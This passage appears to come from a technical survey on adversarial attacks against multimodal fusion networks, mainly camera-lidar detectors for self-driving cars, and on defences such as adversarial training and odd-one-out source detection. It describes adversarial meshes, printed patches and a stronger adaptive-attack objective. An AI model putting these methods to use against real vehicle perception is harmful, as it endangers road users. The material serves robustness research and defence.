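The branches differ partly because the attacker can control more through the camera. Lidar points in this study have coordinates but no colour, so the lidar gradient can change only the 486 numbers that define the object's shape. The image gradient can also change 24,000 colour values. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of object harms the detector mainly through the camera, but it does not show that the lidar branch is robust. The 200 false points that hid nearly every car from MVX-Net suggest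 that it is not, although MVX-Net is a different detector.

Neither blocked-gradient attack is a single-source attack as defined earlier, because the mesh appears in both sensors' data whichever gradient the attacker uses. For example, a shape chosen for its effect on the image also changes the lidar points. A single-source attack would need an object that is adversarial in one sensor's data and ordinary in the other's.

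Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, ran this test on two newer fusion detectors. They inserted a simulated traffic cone into scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, and altered its colours and shape so that the detector would miss it. Then they swapped the ordinary cone for the adversarial one in the data of one sensor at a time. The table gives the detector's average confidence that there is a cone at that spot:

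| Cone in camera image | Cone in lidar data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| adversarial | ordinary | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| ordinary | adversarial | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| adversarial | adversarial | 0.180 | 0.017 |

DeepInteraction failed mainly through the camera, as MMF did, but BEVFusion failed mainly through the lidar, so an engineer cannot assume that the camera is always the source to protect. These numbers also depend on the attack budgets, which allowed colour changes of up to 40 percent of their range and surface shifts of up to 10 centimetres. Cui and colleagues did not optimise a separate cone for each sensor, so a dedicated single-source attack might do more damage than the middle rows show.

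### Training against one object that keeps changing

Tu and colleagues state their training objective in the usual form, with a separate worst case for every scene. What they actually do is closer to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x \text{ with } M),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $M$ is the mesh. The maximum now stands outside the average, because all scenes share one mesh.

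Even this maximum takes far too much computation to find again for every batch. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed around 20 hours on one graphics processor to optimise a single camouflage pattern for a car. Tu and colleagues instead keep the same mesh throughout training. They update it five times, update the detector once, and continue from the current mesh. This adapts a method called free adversarial training. The mesh can adjust as the detector changes, but it may never be the worst-case mesh for the current weights.

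Their best version adds *feature denoising* to the image branch. After each block of layers, an extra step replaces every feature with a weighted average of similar features elsewhere in the image, which weakens isolated disturbances. The results on XENITH were:

| Defence | Missed cars (%) | Either failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.15 | 49.76 |
| JPEG compression of the image | 43.19 | 49.60 |
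| adversarial training | 7.83 | 14.97 |
| adversarial training with feature denoising | 3.57 | 10.82 |

Clean average precision fell from 84.64 to 83.97 with denoising, and by about half a point with adversarial training alone. The optimised mesh caused failures in the best defended detector only slightly more often than a random mesh did in the undefended detector (9.17 percent of cases).

JPEG compression removes fine detail from an image, where many adversarial perturbations are concentrated. Tu and colleagues suspect that this defense failed because the mesh has to work at many distances and angles, so it cannot depend on details visible only from close up.

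Adversarial training succeeded here but did little for Wang and colleagues, probably because this task was easier. The mesh covers only the roof, so both sensors still record most of the car correctly, whereas an attack on the whole image leaves no part of it intact. Wang and colleagues also got better results when they confined attacks to the boxes around cars. A single shared mesh is also a much narrower threat than a new perturbation for every scene, and the detector could learn to recognise its typical appearance. Tu and colleagues warn that the defence is specific to this threat and may not generalise to perturbations absent from training.

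Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial patches were much less effective when one pattern was reused across objects. Their patches covered 10 percent of each object's box in the image. When they optimised a new patch for every object in every frame, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 29.1 percent. With one patch for each category of object, it fell only to 61.4 percent. A detector that withstands an adversarial object reused across scenes may therefore still fail against one designed for a particular car on a particular street. *SABER* (2025), which presents a later attack on camera-only detectors, criticises roof-mounted objects for altering the target vehicle's shape and notes that the studies using them considered only a single camera view.

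### Why false detections at a distance remained

Adversarial training with denoising reduced missed cars by more than 90 percent but false detections by only about a third, from 11.77 to 7.53 percent. Many of these false detections were far from the mesh.

Part of the cause is how pixels are matched to lidar points. A distant lidar point receives the wrong image features if its match is off by a few pixels and falls on the mesh. Tu and colleagues give two reasons for this. One is that a camera takes its picture in an instant, while a lidar scans as it rotates, so the vehicle has moved between the picture and most of the lidar measurements. If the image has 20 pixels per degree and the vehicle turns by a quarter of a degree in that time, the point lands five pixels from where it should. The other is that each feature in the image branch summarises an area larger than one pixel, so the mesh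 also affects features just outside its outline.

Training changes the network's weights, but it does not correct the geometry of this matching. The detector would have to learn that strong car-like features at a distant point may belong to something much closer, and it has little other evidence at that point because lidar points thin out with distance. For the car under the mesh, however, the detector can learn to rely on plenty of correct lidar points and pixels. Tu and colleagues conclude that the fusion step itself needs to account for 3D geometry and the time at which each point was measured.

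### Patches that change only the camera image

A flat printed patch is a better test of single-source robustness, because it changes the image but barely changes the shape that the lidar measures. The road patch described earlier, from Cheng and colleagues' *Fusion is Not Enough*, harmed the detector BEVFusion-PKU most, but the researchers tested it at only one intersection. The recording vehicle was waiting at a traffic light, and they optimised the patch on the first 245 frames and tested it on the remaining 245.

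The camera contributes less than lidar to these detectors' accuracy. In published results, BEVFusion-PKU reaches an mAP of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 when trained with lidar alone and 0.227 with the camera alone. Adding the camera to lidar raises mAP by only 3 points, yet an attack through the camera more than halved the detector's accuracy.

The attack weakens with distance. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, reduced mAP by 59 to 71 percent when it lay between 7 and 9 metres ahead, but by less than 1 percent at 10 metres. In a simulator, a patch half a metre square on a vehicle lowered DeepInteraction's confidence by 79 percent at 5 metres and by 4 percent at 15 metres. Training on patches therefore has to cover the short distances at which they work, where a driver also has the least time to react.

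Cheng and colleagues also printed a patch and photographed it on a closed road with three people standing nearby. They replaced the front-camera images in recorded driving data with these photographs and kept the original lidar points. The average confidence for the three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. As a defence, they recommend a different image backbone rather than adversarial training.

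Zhu and colleagues measured the robustness of BEVFusion more broadly, on the nuScenes validation data, and compared it with TransFusion, which has similar clean accuracy. The table gives mAP in percent:

| Change to the camera images | TransFusion | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| random Gaussian noise | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| optimised patches on 1 percent of each object's box | 62.5 | 57.0 |
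| optimised patches on 5 percent | 55.6 | 39.1 |
| optimised patches on 10 percent | 46.5 | 29.1 |

Random noise over the entire image lowered BEVFusion's score by about 5 points, whereas small optimised patches lowered it by up to 39. TransFusion was more robust to attacks on the image, but BEVFusion was more robust when the attacker perturbed only the lidar points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the stage at which each model uses the image. TransFusion makes its first proposals of object locations from lidar features alone, while BEVFusion uses both sensors from the start. Even before any adversarial training, a design that protects the detector from attacks on one source can therefore leave it more exposed to attacks on the other.

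The attacks in the table treat each camera view separately. Zhu and colleagues also fixed patches to objects in 3D space, so that neighbouring cameras recorded the same patch from different angles. BEVFusion was still vulnerable to these geometrically consistent patches. For objects visible to two cameras, patches covering 10 percent of the box lowered its nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with measures of box accuracy, from 66.4 to 50.8. TransFusion's score fell from 66.8 to 62.8.

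### The missing experiments on newer detectors

Zhu, Cheng, Cui and their respective colleagues attacked camera–lidar detectors that had ordinary training, and did not train them on the attacks. Most work from 2025 and 2026 also attacks detectors without adversarially training them. *ATLAS* (2026) is a large benchmark for lidar attacks that inject or remove points in real driving sequences, and it includes camera–lidar detectors. It could be used to test adversarially trained detectors, but it is not a defence. Tu and colleagues' 2021 experiment remains the main evidence that adversarial training can protect a 3D fusion detector.

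The situation is similar for detectors that fuse camera and radar. Zhou and colleagues recommend training that accounts for attacks, but they evaluated pretrained models. For CRN, one of their two object detectors, the strongest Gaussian blur of the camera image lowered mAP by 25 percent, while adding false points equal to half the original radar data lowered it by 7 percent. They explain that such detectors often propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which discards many false points. Adversarial training on the radar alone would therefore bring little improvement, at least against these simple distortions.

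Repeating Tu and colleagues' training on a newer detector also requires a more elaborate simulation. BEVFusion combines the current lidar scan with nine earlier ones, made while the vehicle was at other positions. Cui and colleagues tested a shortcut that inserts the cone only into the current scan. The detector's confidence in the ordinary cone fell from 0.443 to 0.327 because nine of the ten scans showed no cone. The measured effect of the attack was also only about half as large, a drop of 0.136 instead of 0.263. Training with this shortcut would show the detector objects that appear only in the latest scan, and the detector could learn to handle those without becoming robust to objects that are present in every scan.

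## Training only the fusion layers

An engineer can leave the branches of a fusion network unchanged and adversarially train only the layers that combine them. The branches keep what they learned from clean data, and the fusion layers learn to ignore a branch whose input an attacker has changed. Yang and colleagues presented this method at a computer vision conference in 2021 and tested it on three tasks, each with three input sources. On street scenes from KITTI, it raised the average precision for cars under single-source attacks from below 15 percent to at least 85 percent. That gain depends on an extra network that detects the perturbed source, and no one appears to have published an attack designed to defeat it.

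Yang and colleagues kept the branches unchanged because adversarially training a whole network usually takes extra computation and lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Kim and Ghosh had earlier trained only the layers from the fusion onwards, but they used random noise, and their results were mixed.

### The training step

The method starts from a middle- or late-fusion network that already works on clean data, with branches $g_1,\dots,g_k$ and fusion layers $h$. Yang and colleagues add a small detector $o$, which they call an odd-one-out network. It takes the features $z_1,\dots,z_k$ from all the branches and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. For $i \le k$, the $i$-th is the probability that source $i$ is the perturbed one, and the last is the probability that every source is clean.

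They also replace the point where the branches meet with $k+1$ shallow networks. Network $e_i$ combines every source except source $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The detector's probabilities are the weights in the sum that goes on to the later layers:

$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o(z)_i\, e_i(z).$$

Suppose the detector assigns a probability of 0.90 to the camera image being attacked, 0.04 to the lidar depth, 0.03 to the stereo depth and 0.03 to all inputs being clean. The network that ignores the image then has a weight of 0.90, but the image still reaches the output through the other three networks, whose weights total 0.10. An attacker who controls the image can therefore try to mislead the detector, or to make the image features so extreme that they corrupt the output even at a weight of 0.10.

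One training step looks like this:

```
draw an example (x_1, ..., x_k, y)
z = (g_1(x_1), ..., g_k(x_k))                # fixed branches
loss = L(h(z, o(z)), y) - log o(z)[k+1]      # clean example
for i = 1, ..., k:
    d  = attack on source i against the full network, detector included
    z* = z with its i-th entry replaced by g_i(x_i + d)
    loss = loss + L(h(z*, o(z*)), y) - log o(z*)[i]
change the weights of h and o to lower the loss
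```

For each attack, the task loss $L$ trains the fusion layers to give the right answer despite the perturbation, and the logarithmic term trains the detector to identify which source the attack changed. The detector needs no manual labels, since the attacked source is already known during training.

Summing the task losses is equivalent to averaging them, so the weakest source gets no priority. The attack also requires gradients through the branches, even though their weights never change. With three sources and ten PGD steps per attack, each example needs thirty forward and backward passes through the network before each weight update.

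### Three tasks with three sources each

The KITTI detector draws two-dimensional boxes on the camera image. Its sources are the colour image, a depth map from the lidar, and a second depth map that a neural network estimates from a pair of camera images. The attacker may change any value in one source by up to 16/256 of its range.

EPIC-Kitchens is a collection of 39,596 video clips that people recorded with head-mounted cameras while cooking. The network must label the action in each clip with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. It receives video frames, sound, and optical flow, which maps how each part of the picture moves between frames. CMU-MOSI is a set of 93 filmed movie reviews cut into short segments. The network uses video, sound and text to classify the speaker's opinion as positive or negative. The budgets for frames, sound and text are the ones given earlier, and optical flow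 has the same budget as the frames.

Yang and colleagues also trained two of the comparison networks on single-source attacks. One uses Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer, and the other uses *gating*, which multiplies each source's features by a factor computed from the inputs. For each attack, they also trained an "oracle", a network with only the two clean sources, to represent a detector that always identifies the perturbed source correctly.

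### Street scenes

The average precision for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI, in percent, was:

| Network | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concatenation, clean training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.58 | 3.57 |
| mean fusion, clean training | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.16 | 3.08 |
| latent ensemble, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 9.39 |
| gating, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
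| full method | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Networks with ordinary training were vulnerable to an attack on one source even when the other two were clean, and training on attacks did not reliably fix this. After this training, the latent ensemble lost 22 points of precision on clean data and did worse under the image attack than a network with no defence, although it had handled noise well in Kim and Ghosh's experiments. Gating did much better with the same kind of training data, so the design of the fusion layers matters at least as much as training them on attacks.

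The full method came within 3 to 5.4 points of the oracle. KITTI suits the method well because its sources are close to interchangeable, so ignoring any one of them reduces accuracy very little. A detector reached 92.9 percent for these cars with the colour image alone, 87.0 with lidar depth alone and 88.3 with stereo depth alone.

### Kitchen videos

The method was less effective on EPIC-Kitchens, where the sources overlap less. The network with concatenation classified 30.2 percent of actions correctly on clean clips and none under any of the three attacks. The full method reached 31.4 percent on clean clips, 16.8 percent with the frames under attack, and 22.1 percent with either the optical flow or the sound under attack. Gating reached 6.2 percent with the frames under attack, 14.3 percent with the optical flow, and 7.0 percent with the sound.

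Part of the shortfall is unavoidable for a method that works by ignoring a source. Without the frames, even the oracle classified only 21.9 percent of actions correctly, because sound and movement often don't reveal which object someone is holding. The detector also made more mistakes than on KITTI. It identified 73.4 percent of attacks on the frames, compared with 93.5 percent of attacks on the colour image in KITTI, and it wrongly flagged a source in a third of the clean kitchen clips. If sound and movement have little in common in a clip, the detector has little to compare the frames with.

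Yang and colleagues describe their results as within 20 percent of the oracle, which is slightly generous if they mean a relative difference, since 16.8 is 23 percent below 21.9. The oracle is also not a strict upper limit, because an attacked source can still contain useful information. For cyclists with the lidar depth under attack, the full method scored half a point more than the oracle.

### How much of the gain comes from the detector?

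In their *Supplementary Materials*, Yang, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiments with a random detector in place of the trained one. On KITTI, the average precision for cars under the three attacks fell to 17.9, 1.8 and 1.1 percent, about the level of a network with no defence. On EPIC-Kitchens, performance fell to zero. So in both tasks, adversarial training of the fusion layers gave almost no protection without a working detector to identify which source to ignore.

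The result was different for the film reviews. The table shows the percentage of segments that each network correctly classified as positive or negative; guessing would give 50 percent.

| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| concatenation, clean training | 79.82 | 56.92 | 51.23 | 39.50 |
| gating, trained on attacks | 78.82 | 69.31 | 64.23 | 59.39 |
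| full method with random detector | 75.41 | 74.48 | 61.65 | 62.98 |
| full method | 82.03 | 73.18 | 69.94 | 66.13 |
| adversarial training of the whole network | 61.23 | 74.38 | 70.34 | 69.94 |
| oracle | – | 78.64 | 73.36 | 69.82 |

With a random detector, the network still gained 23 points under the text attack, and the trained detector added only three more. Under the sound attack, the random detector did slightly better than the trained one, possibly because the attacks on this task are milder relative to the information that remains. Replacing one word per sentence leaves most of the text intact, so the fusion layers can learn to tolerate the change without excluding the source.

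The table also contains the only direct comparison with adversarial training of the whole network. That network was more accurate under attack than on clean data, where its accuracy was 61.23 percent. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the three scores above that figure must overstate the network's robustness. Perhaps training adapted the network to perturbed inputs, and the test attack did not include milder perturbations. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that training the branches adds robustness, and also weak evidence of how much such training reduces clean accuracy when it is done well.

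### What stays unprotected

Fixing the branches saves less training when the fusion layers make up more of the network. Yang and colleagues point out that they trained only about 3.3 percent of the KITTI network's weights (6.8 million of 208 million), and the share was 4.6 percent for the film reviews. But they trained about two thirds of the kitchen network's weights (57.9 million of 88.7 million), because that network has small branches and large fusion layers.

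Training only the fusion layers leaves the branches as fragile as before. A tiny change to the pixels can still turn the image features into those of a different scene, and all the protection comes after the branches. The random-detector results on KITTI and EPIC-Kitchens show what happens when the detector misses the attack. A robust branch would also preserve some of the information in the attacked source, which matters most when that source is hard to replace. In the film reviews, text is the best single source, and a network that ignores it can reach only about 70 percent.

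Fragile branches also help attackers who know little about the network. In one test on EPIC-Kitchens, Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a single branch, generated perturbations against that classifier, and applied them to the fusion network. This attacker did not know how the network fused its sources or what the clean sources contained. The undefended network's verb recognition accuracy still fell from 59.0 percent to 1.5 percent or less.

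The method needs at least three sources, so that the clean ones outnumber the perturbed one. With only two, a detector would have to recognise perturbed features by their unusual appearance. Yang and colleagues limit their claims to three or more sources and to digital attacks on one of them. These limits exclude most of the camera–lidar detectors discussed so far.

Three input sources may come from fewer than three sensors. The stereo depth in KITTI comes from camera images, so a printed patch on a car could alter both the colour image and the stereo depth, leaving only the lidar unaltered. The two altered sources might then agree, and the detector would treat the lidar as the attacked source. Optical flow has the same problem because it is calculated from the video frames. The attacks in the experiments avoid this by changing one source after the others have been calculated.

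### Was the defence tested hard enough?

All the main tests used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker computes gradients through the full network, including the detector. Weaker attacks, with perturbations computed from single-branch classifiers, showed little difference between the gating network and the full method. With the frames under attack, the gating network recognised 56.9 percent of verbs and the full method 58.0 percent. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy fell to 26.0 percent for the gating network and 48.0 percent for the full method.

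A stronger attack might do to the detector what the adaptive attack did to gating. The test attack maximises the task loss and affects the detector only indirectly. Once the detector is almost certain that source $i$ is perturbed, small changes to the input barely alter its output, so the gradient may be a poor guide to perturbations that would mislead it. An attacker could add a second goal to the loss:

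$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_i}\; L\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\delta,\dots,x_k),y\big) + \lambda \log o(z^*)_j, \qquad j \ne i.$$

The added term favors perturbations that make the detector identify a clean source $j$ as the attacked one. If the attack succeeds, the fusion layers discard information from the clean source and keep information from the perturbed one. It would be sensible to add more PGD steps, several random starts and gradient-free attacks, because gradient attacks often overestimated robustness in Maini and colleagues' experiments with single images.

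Weak evidence suggests that the main attack was not the strongest available. When Yang and colleagues aimed the perturbation at a randomly chosen wrong answer, verb accuracy with the frames under attack was 45.1 percent, three points lower than under the main attack. But clean accuracy also differed slightly between the two tests, so they probably used separately trained networks.

Later researchers have cited the method more often than they have tested it against attacks. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) introduces strong attacks on networks that combine sound and video. It lists Yang and colleagues' method among the defences for comparison, but reports results only for four others. The test would not have been fair, since those networks have two sources and the attacker perturbs both.

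One result from that paper does suggest that a detector of inconsistent sources is hard to evade. Across four attack algorithms, the perturbations that most often fooled unfamiliar networks also made the sound and video features least similar. Adding a term that pushes the features apart made the attack stronger. If harmful perturbations generally create disagreement between sources, an attacker who has to avoid disagreement must use a weaker attack. How much weaker is still unknown, but a certified defence would settle it by proof instead of experiment. Li and colleagues name MMCert as the first such defence for networks with several sources. Its guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input.

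### Does fusion alone add robustness?

Yang and colleagues found that on KITTI and EPIC-Kitchens, an ordinarily trained three-source network did not perform significantly better under attack than a network using only the attacked source. Wang and colleagues found that camera–lidar fusion is usually more robust to single-source attacks than a single sensor. Both groups used YOLO-style detectors and KITTI, so the disagreement needs an explanation.

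The strength of the attacks probably accounts for most of it. Yang and colleagues' image budget was about eight times the one Wang and colleagues used in training. If every network scores close to zero, the scores can't show any advantage of fusion. Yang and colleagues also maximised the whole detection loss, including the confidence that an object is present, not just the errors in box coordinates. They altered the finished depth map instead of moving lidar points, which gives the attacker finer control.

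The networks also differed. For KITTI, Yang and colleagues first trained each branch as part of a complete detector, then trained a thin fusion layer on top. Each branch could therefore detect cars on its own, and a perturbed branch could presumably produce strong evidence for cars that were not there. Wang and colleagues trained their main detectors on both sensors from the start, so those detectors could develop features that depend on both.

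On early and late fusion, the two studies reached opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust before adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found it much less robust in a preliminary experiment on UCF-101, a set of short videos of human actions. They treated two to five frames of a video as separate sources and attacked one of them. The early-fusion network joined the frames into one large picture, and the late-fusion network processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs. Accuracy, in percent, was:

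| Number of frames | Early, clean | Early, one frame attacked | Late, clean | Late, one frame attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7 | 16.3 | 72.4 | 46.9 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 62.0 |
| 4 | 68.3 | 20.0 | 74.0 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 22.5 | 73.5 | 67.0 |

They argue that early fusion lets the attacked input influence how the network extracts features from the clean ones. That argument should also apply to a camera image and a depth map, but it does not fit Wang and colleagues' result. Whether early or later fusion is more robust seems to depend on the data and the attack, and neither study isolates the cause.

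The last column is more relevant to the original question. With five frames and no adversarial training, late fusion's accuracy fell only from 73.5 to 67.0 percent under attack, so Yang and colleagues' data include a case in which fusion alone adds a lot of robustness. Frames from one video are nearly identical, so the four clean ones can outweigh the perturbed one. The kitchen videos have only two clean sources to offset the attacked one, and the sources often contain different information. Averaging still helped a little. When the frames were attacked, mean fusion almost never ranked the correct verb first, but it ranked that verb in its top five in 58.1 percent of clips, against 25.0 percent for concatenation. To make the top prediction wrong, the attacker needs to raise only one of the 125 wrong verbs above the correct one.

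A driving simulation supports the view that fusion helps against limited attacks. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, from Armory, a software test bed for attacks and defences, compares detectors with and without a depth image. In street scenes, an adversarial patch lowered the mAP of the colour-only detector from 0.79 to 0.38 and that of the detector with depth from 0.90 to 0.50. In scenes viewed from above, the scores fell from 0.60 to 0.04 and from 0.58 to 0.19, respectively. These were not single-source attacks, because the patch changed both colour and depth, according to Armory's *Scenarios*, and each test used only 15 or 20 images. Extra sources can do harm when the attacker may perturb both sources everywhere. *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Tian and Xu in which combining sound and video made networks less robust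 to attacks on both.

Comparisons between fusion and a single sensor also usually fix the source under attack. A real attacker may be able to choose the source, and each added source gives them another option, which *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* describes as a larger attack surface. For example, Yang and colleagues' undefended KITTI network with concatenation was even worse at detecting cars under attacks on the lidar depth than under attacks on the image. Adding lidar could make such a network more robust to image attacks but less robust to an attacker who picks the weakest source. *Fusion is Not Enough* argues that this source limits the whole network's robustness.

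## How reliance on one dominant source limits robustness

Many fusion networks rely mainly on one source even though the others also contain useful information. An attacker who can perturb that source may need only a small change to make the network fail. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) derived a bound that explains this weakness and developed a training method that corrects the imbalance. On one set of audio-visual clips, the method raised accuracy under attacks on the sound from 11.0 to 32.7 percent without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone reached 36.9 percent, and combining the two reached 46.4 percent. On two other datasets, adding the method to adversarial training barely improved robustness.

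### Dominant, informative and vulnerable sources

A source is *dominant* if the trained network depends on it much more than on the others. Researchers can measure this by deleting each source in turn and recording how far accuracy falls. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 methods for correcting imbalance and uses the Shapley value. This value averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. With two sources, the difference between their Shapley values is the network's accuracy with only source 1 minus its accuracy with only source 2.

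A source can be *informative*, meaning that a network trained on it alone does well, and still have little influence in a fusion network. On Food-101, a set of food photographs with accompanying text, Xu and colleagues' network trained on photographs alone classified 65.7 percent correctly, and the one trained on text alone 86.2 percent. Yang, Wei and colleagues trained a network on both, and its accuracy fell from 82.2 to 5.0 percent when they deleted the text. The two studies used different networks, and a network that always had text during training may perform badly without it, but the gap between 65.7 and 5.0 percent is very large.

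The dominant source need not be the more informative one. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) describes vision as more informative than sound in CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express emotions, but underused after ordinary training. But which source is more informative depends on the network and its training. On the same dataset, Xu and colleagues measured slightly higher accuracy for sound alone than for vision alone.

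A source is *vulnerable* if a small perturbation changes its features a lot. Dominance is mainly a problem when the dominant source is vulnerable and the attacker can perturb it. In the Food-101 network, PGD attacks on the photographs lowered accuracy only to 72.8 percent, presumably because the network relied heavily on the text.

### How one source comes to dominate

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, trace dominance to the loss that all branches share. Suppose a network adds up class scores from sound and vision. The gradient that reaches either branch contains the factor

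$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y],$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With two classes and untrained branches, $p_y$ is 0.5 and the factor for the correct class is $-0.5$. Once the audio branch gives the correct class a lead of 3, $p_y$ rises to 0.95 and the factor shrinks to about $-0.05$. The vision branch now receives about a tenth of its original training signal, although it has learned nothing yet. The audio branch's signal shrinks by the same factor, but that branch has less left to learn.

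Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by taking the branches out of a trained fusion network and fitting a new classifier to each. On VGGSound, a large set of clips of everyday sounds, each branch did worse than a network trained on that source alone, and the gap was larger for the vision branch. Imbalance can also cancel the benefit of fusion. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that the best single-source network often outperformed the fusion network, partly because the sources overfit at different rates.

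A network may not learn the most helpful source first. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) develops a theory of this effect for networks without nonlinearities. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the network first learns the source that lowers the loss less. Scale is one possible reason, since multiplying all values in a source by ten can speed up learning from that source without adding information.

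Chance also affects which sources a network relies on. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that a simplified network trained jointly on several sources may learn from only some of them, favouring those that happen to fit its branches' random initial weights. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes lasting effects of early training, even when the sources are equivalent, such as the two images from a stereo camera. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that, in experiments on detecting defects from colour and depth images, blurring the images early in training did damage that longer training could not repair. Adversarial training that starts from an ordinarily trained network may therefore inherit an imbalance that is hard to remove.

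### A bound on the smallest successful perturbation

Yang, Wei and colleagues analyse a classifier with two separate branches whose features go into one linear layer. For the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $j$, the difference between their scores is

$$G = c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2 + \beta.$$

The *margin* $m_i$ is the distance of source $i$'s features from the boundary between the two classes based on that source alone, and is negative if the features lie on the wrong side. The linear layer's weight on this margin is $c_i$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The classifier gives the correct class the higher score as long as $G$ is positive.

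Let $\tau_i$ be the most that $m_i$ can change per unit of perturbation, measured in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation of size $r$ in source 1 lowers $G$ by at most $c_1\tau_1 r$, so an attacker who controls only source 1 needs at least

$$r_1 \ge \frac{G}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

The product $\eta_i=c_i\tau_i$, which Yang, Wei and colleagues call the *vulnerability indicator*, combines the network's reliance on a source with the source's sensitivity. The guaranteed radius has the same numerator for both sources, so the source with the larger $\eta_i$ has the smaller radius.

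If the attacker can divide one Euclidean budget between both sources, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$r \ge \frac{G}{\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}}.$$

When $\eta_1$ is four times $\eta_2$, this radius is only 3 percent smaller than the one for source 1 alone, so an attacker who controls the dominant, vulnerable source gains almost nothing by also perturbing the other. This all-source attack differs from the one defined earlier, which has a separate budget for each source.

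These are lower bounds, so the smallest successful perturbation may be larger, and a source with a smaller bound is not necessarily easier to attack. A guarantee must also cover every wrong class, because the class with the second-highest score may not be the easiest for the attacker to reach.

The formula also implies that an attacker needs a large perturbation to succeed through a neglected source. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that misleading content in an underweighted source may escape the model's consistency checks. The bound does not rule this out, since such content need not be a small change to a clean input.

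### A two-source example

Suppose sound has weight 2, margin 1.5 and sensitivity 2, while vision has weight 1, margin 0.2 and sensitivity 1. With $\beta=0$, the score difference is $2\cdot1.5+0.2=3.2$. The guaranteed radius is $3.2/4=0.80$ for an attack on sound and 3.20 for an attack on vision.

Now suppose the engineer has already done some adversarial training on the sound, and more of it lowers the sensitivity from 2 to 1.8 but also lowers the sound's margin from 1.5 to 1.4. Alternatively, the engineer could train the vision branch properly and raise its margin from 0.2 to 1.4. All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the formula:

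| Network | Radius, sound attacked | Radius, vision attacked | Radius, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.78 |
| more adversarial training on sound | 0.83 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| larger vision margin | 1.10 | 4.40 | 1.07 |
| larger vision margin, sound weight 0.5 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.52 |
| larger vision margin, sound weight 0.27 | 3.34 | 1.81 | 1.59 |

Improving the vision branch helps against attacks on the sound because the attacker has to overcome a larger score difference. To match this gain, adversarial training would have to lower the sound branch's sensitivity by 27 percent without reducing its margin. That may well be possible in a network with no previous adversarial training, so the example supports improving the vision branch only once further training on the sound brings little improvement.

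The last two rows show that maximizing the worst single-source radius conflicts with maximizing the all-source radius. If both margins are positive and $\beta=0$, the worst single-source radius is largest when $\eta_1=\eta_2$, which here means a sound weight of 0.5. Kim and Ghosh's balance condition similarly requires equal damage from either source. The all-source radius is largest when each $\eta_i$ is proportional to $m_i/\tau_i$, which shifts weight towards the source that is more robust by itself. In the last row, this makes vision the weaker source. These optima apply to a single input, but a trained linear layer must use the same weights for all inputs.

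### Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training

Yang, Wei and colleagues' method, *Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training* (CRMT), first strengthens the weaker branch and then adjusts the fusion weights. An ordinary linear layer mixes these two tasks, because changing its weights alters both $m_i$ and $c_i$. CRMT separates them by giving each source $i$ a unit vector $u_{i,k}$ for every class $k$, with the vectors for different classes at right angles. The score of class $k$ is

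$$f_k = \sum_i a_{i,k}\,s_{i,k} + b_k, \qquad s_{i,k}=u_{i,k}^\top g_i(x_i).$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score from one source, and $a_{i,k}$ is its weight in the fusion.

In the first step, CRMT trains the whole network with the usual classification loss plus a multiple of

$$\log \sum_i \frac{\sum_{k\ne y} e^{s_{i,k}}}{e^{s_{i,y}}}.$$

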